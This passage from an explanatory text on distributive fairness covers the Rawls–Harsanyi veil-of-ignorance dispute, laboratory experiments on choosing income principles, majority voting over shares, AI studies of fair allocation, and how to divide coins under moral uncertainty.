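Rawls's second condition also seems to support less than he wanted. If people care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum, they have a reason to guarantee that minimum, but not to raise it as far as possible however much others lose. The philosopher R. M. Hare compared this with insuring a house against fire, where we pay to rule out a disaster but don't spend everything we have on improving the worst case. If a welfare of 12 is satisfactory, somebody behind the veil might well choose B, where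 the person in the middle has 20 instead of 14.

Rawls also thought that if Harsanyi's method took account of how cautious people would be about so important a choice, its results might almost match those of the difference principle.

One might object to both arguments that nobody ever makes a choice behind the veil. Rawls imagined a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness in their society, and that behind the veil he would have accepted the risk of being a slave. Rawls thought the slaves could not reply that no such choice took place, because Rawls's own contract is just as hypothetical. They would have to show that people behind the veil would reject the principle of maximising average happiness.

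What people would choose behind the veil depends on how we describe it. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is moral, not just technical. Leaving out probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity, whereas assigning equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality. If so, we have to decide which ideals fairness involves before we can use the veil to find out what is fair. The veil can still rule out some options, since Rawls and Harsanyi would both prefer D to A and C.

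### What groups chose in the laboratory

In the 1980s, the researchers Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested what real people choose when they don't know their place. They ran experiments in Florida, Maryland, the Canadian province of Manitoba and Poland, mostly in this way:

1. A group of five people discussed four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom.
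2. The group tried to agree unanimously on one principle.
3. The researchers picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each person a place in it at random.
4. Each person received a payment that depended on that place.

In some sessions, participants instead earned their incomes at a task that the researchers kept secret until the group had chosen.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three-quarters chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose to maximise average income alone, as Harsanyi would have expected, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the researchers had stopped their discussions after five minutes. All 76 groups that had to be unanimous and could talk for longer reached agreement. In the discussions, many participants worried that people without a floor would go hungry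 and that too high a floor would discourage work.

The groups agreed less about how high the floor should be. The averages at the three North American sites ran from about $10,300 to $11,300 a year, slightly above the experiment's poverty level of $10,000. The Polish average was about $19,700. The level can decide the result. In the table, a floor of 12 allows B and a floor of 13 requires D, so the same principle can lead to Harsanyi's choice or Rawls's.

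Later researchers repeated the experiment with 470 people at two American sites. Only 11% ranked maximising the lowest income as their first choice, and the guaranteed floor had an average rank of 1.6 out of 4, where 1 is best. Before the discussion, 58% of participants preferred the principle that their group later chose.

These results show that the floor is popular, but they are a weak test of Rawls. The participants knew their own talents and tastes, and his third condition didn't hold because the worst outcome was a small payment. People who faced a real risk of poverty might be more cautious.

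### Voting

If the three can't agree, they could vote. A majority vote on the shares themselves would never settle the matter if each person voted for whichever division gave them more coins. Ana and Ben could outvote equal shares by backing 600 each and nothing for Chloe. Chloe could then offer Ben 700 and keep 500 herself, after which Ana could offer Chloe 700 and keep 500. Any division can lose in this way, because whenever someone has coins, the other two can vote to split them between themselves.

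People who disagree about which principle to apply would do better to vote on rules before anyone knows who will gain. Even then, majority voting may produce a cycle like the one used to introduce Arrow's theorem. Somebody has to set the order of the votes, and the order can decide the winner.

Perhaps people who lose one vote will win others, so that everyone gains in the end. The economist Francis Edgeworth similarly argued that self-interested people would accept utilitarian policies, because over many decisions each person could expect to come out ahead. Rawls answered that some decisions are too large and lasting for the gains and losses to even out. If a country removes its tariffs on food, industrial workers may gain and landowners may lose permanently.

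The best case for voting is that people who disagree must still decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that keeping the present system is also a choice about distribution, as open to dispute as any other. Governments sometimes make this choice by refusing to change a policy because citizens disagree about what is fair. If nobody can agree on who should get the coins in Ana's drawer, doing nothing means that Ana keeps them.

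A vote can give Chloe a reason to go along with a decision she thinks is unfair, because she had the same say as the others. But the majority can still be wrong about what is fair, as it can when voting on a threshold for needs. The vote's authority depends on that equal say, so if Ana and Ben voted to take away Chloe's vote, she would no longer have this reason to go along with what they decided next.

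Some researchers have tried using AI to find or apply a rule. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an online game in which players with unequal starting money could invest in a shared fund. They trained an AI system to design a way of dividing the proceeds that would win players' votes. Most players preferred its scheme to strict equality and to payment in proportion to what each person had put in. The scheme rewarded people largely for the fraction of their own money that they invested, which helped those who had started with little. In 2025 Koster's team published a similar study of a game about sustaining a shared resource, in which players preferred a simpler scheme that the researchers had based on the AI's and could explain. Players' preferences in a particular game do not establish what is fair. Other researchers have tested language models. Hosseini and Khanna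 (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 some division problems that people had already answered. The models chose to make everyone's share equally valuable to them much less often than people did, though two of the models did so when they could pick from a list. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, had groups of AI agents repeat Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment. The agents favoured the guaranteed floor even more uniformly than people had, but their judgements changed with the model and with the language in which each agent's persona was written. Since models learn from human writing, their agreement with people is little extra evidence that the floor is fair.

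### Acting while unsure

Someone may have to divide the coins before deciding which principle is correct. Suppose an arbitrator is 45% confident that the coins should be divided by need, 30% confident that they should be divided by output and 25% confident that they should be divided equally. The arbitrator could act on the most probable view and divide by need, or choose the division with the smallest expected mistake. In the table, the size of a mistake is the number of coins that go to the wrong person.

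| Division | Mistake if need is right | Mistake if output is right | Mistake if equality is right | Expected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By need | 0 | 500 | 300 | 225 |
| By output | 500 | 0 | 200 | 275 |
| Equal shares | 300 | 200 | 0 | 195 |

Dividing the 1,200 coins equally gives the smallest expected mistake. Although the arbitrator has the least confidence in equality, equal shares are never very far from what the other principles require.

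This method assumes that a misplaced coin is equally bad on every view. Someone who favors dividing by need might say that leaving Chloe a coin short of what she needs is twice as bad as paying Ana a coin less than she earned. If we double the mistakes in the need column, the totals become 225, 500 and 330, and dividing by need becomes the best choice. A similar problem arises when the arbitrator gives a tiny probability to a view on which some mistake is enormously bad, because that view can then determine the decision.

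In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest a method for choosing when views have no common scale. We adjust each view's scores to have the same variance, which gives the views equal influence before we weight them by probability. In this case, the method still favours equal shares, but adding a fourth division could change the result because the variance depends on which divisions are on the list.

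The arbitrator's position differs from the pluralist's, even when their percentages look the same. A pluralist who thinks all three principles matter, with weights of 45%, 30% and 25%, would average the three divisions and give Ana 370 coins, Ben 355 and Chloe 475. The arbitrator thinks only one principle is correct but doesn't know which, so giving each person 400 coins limits the damage of being wrong.
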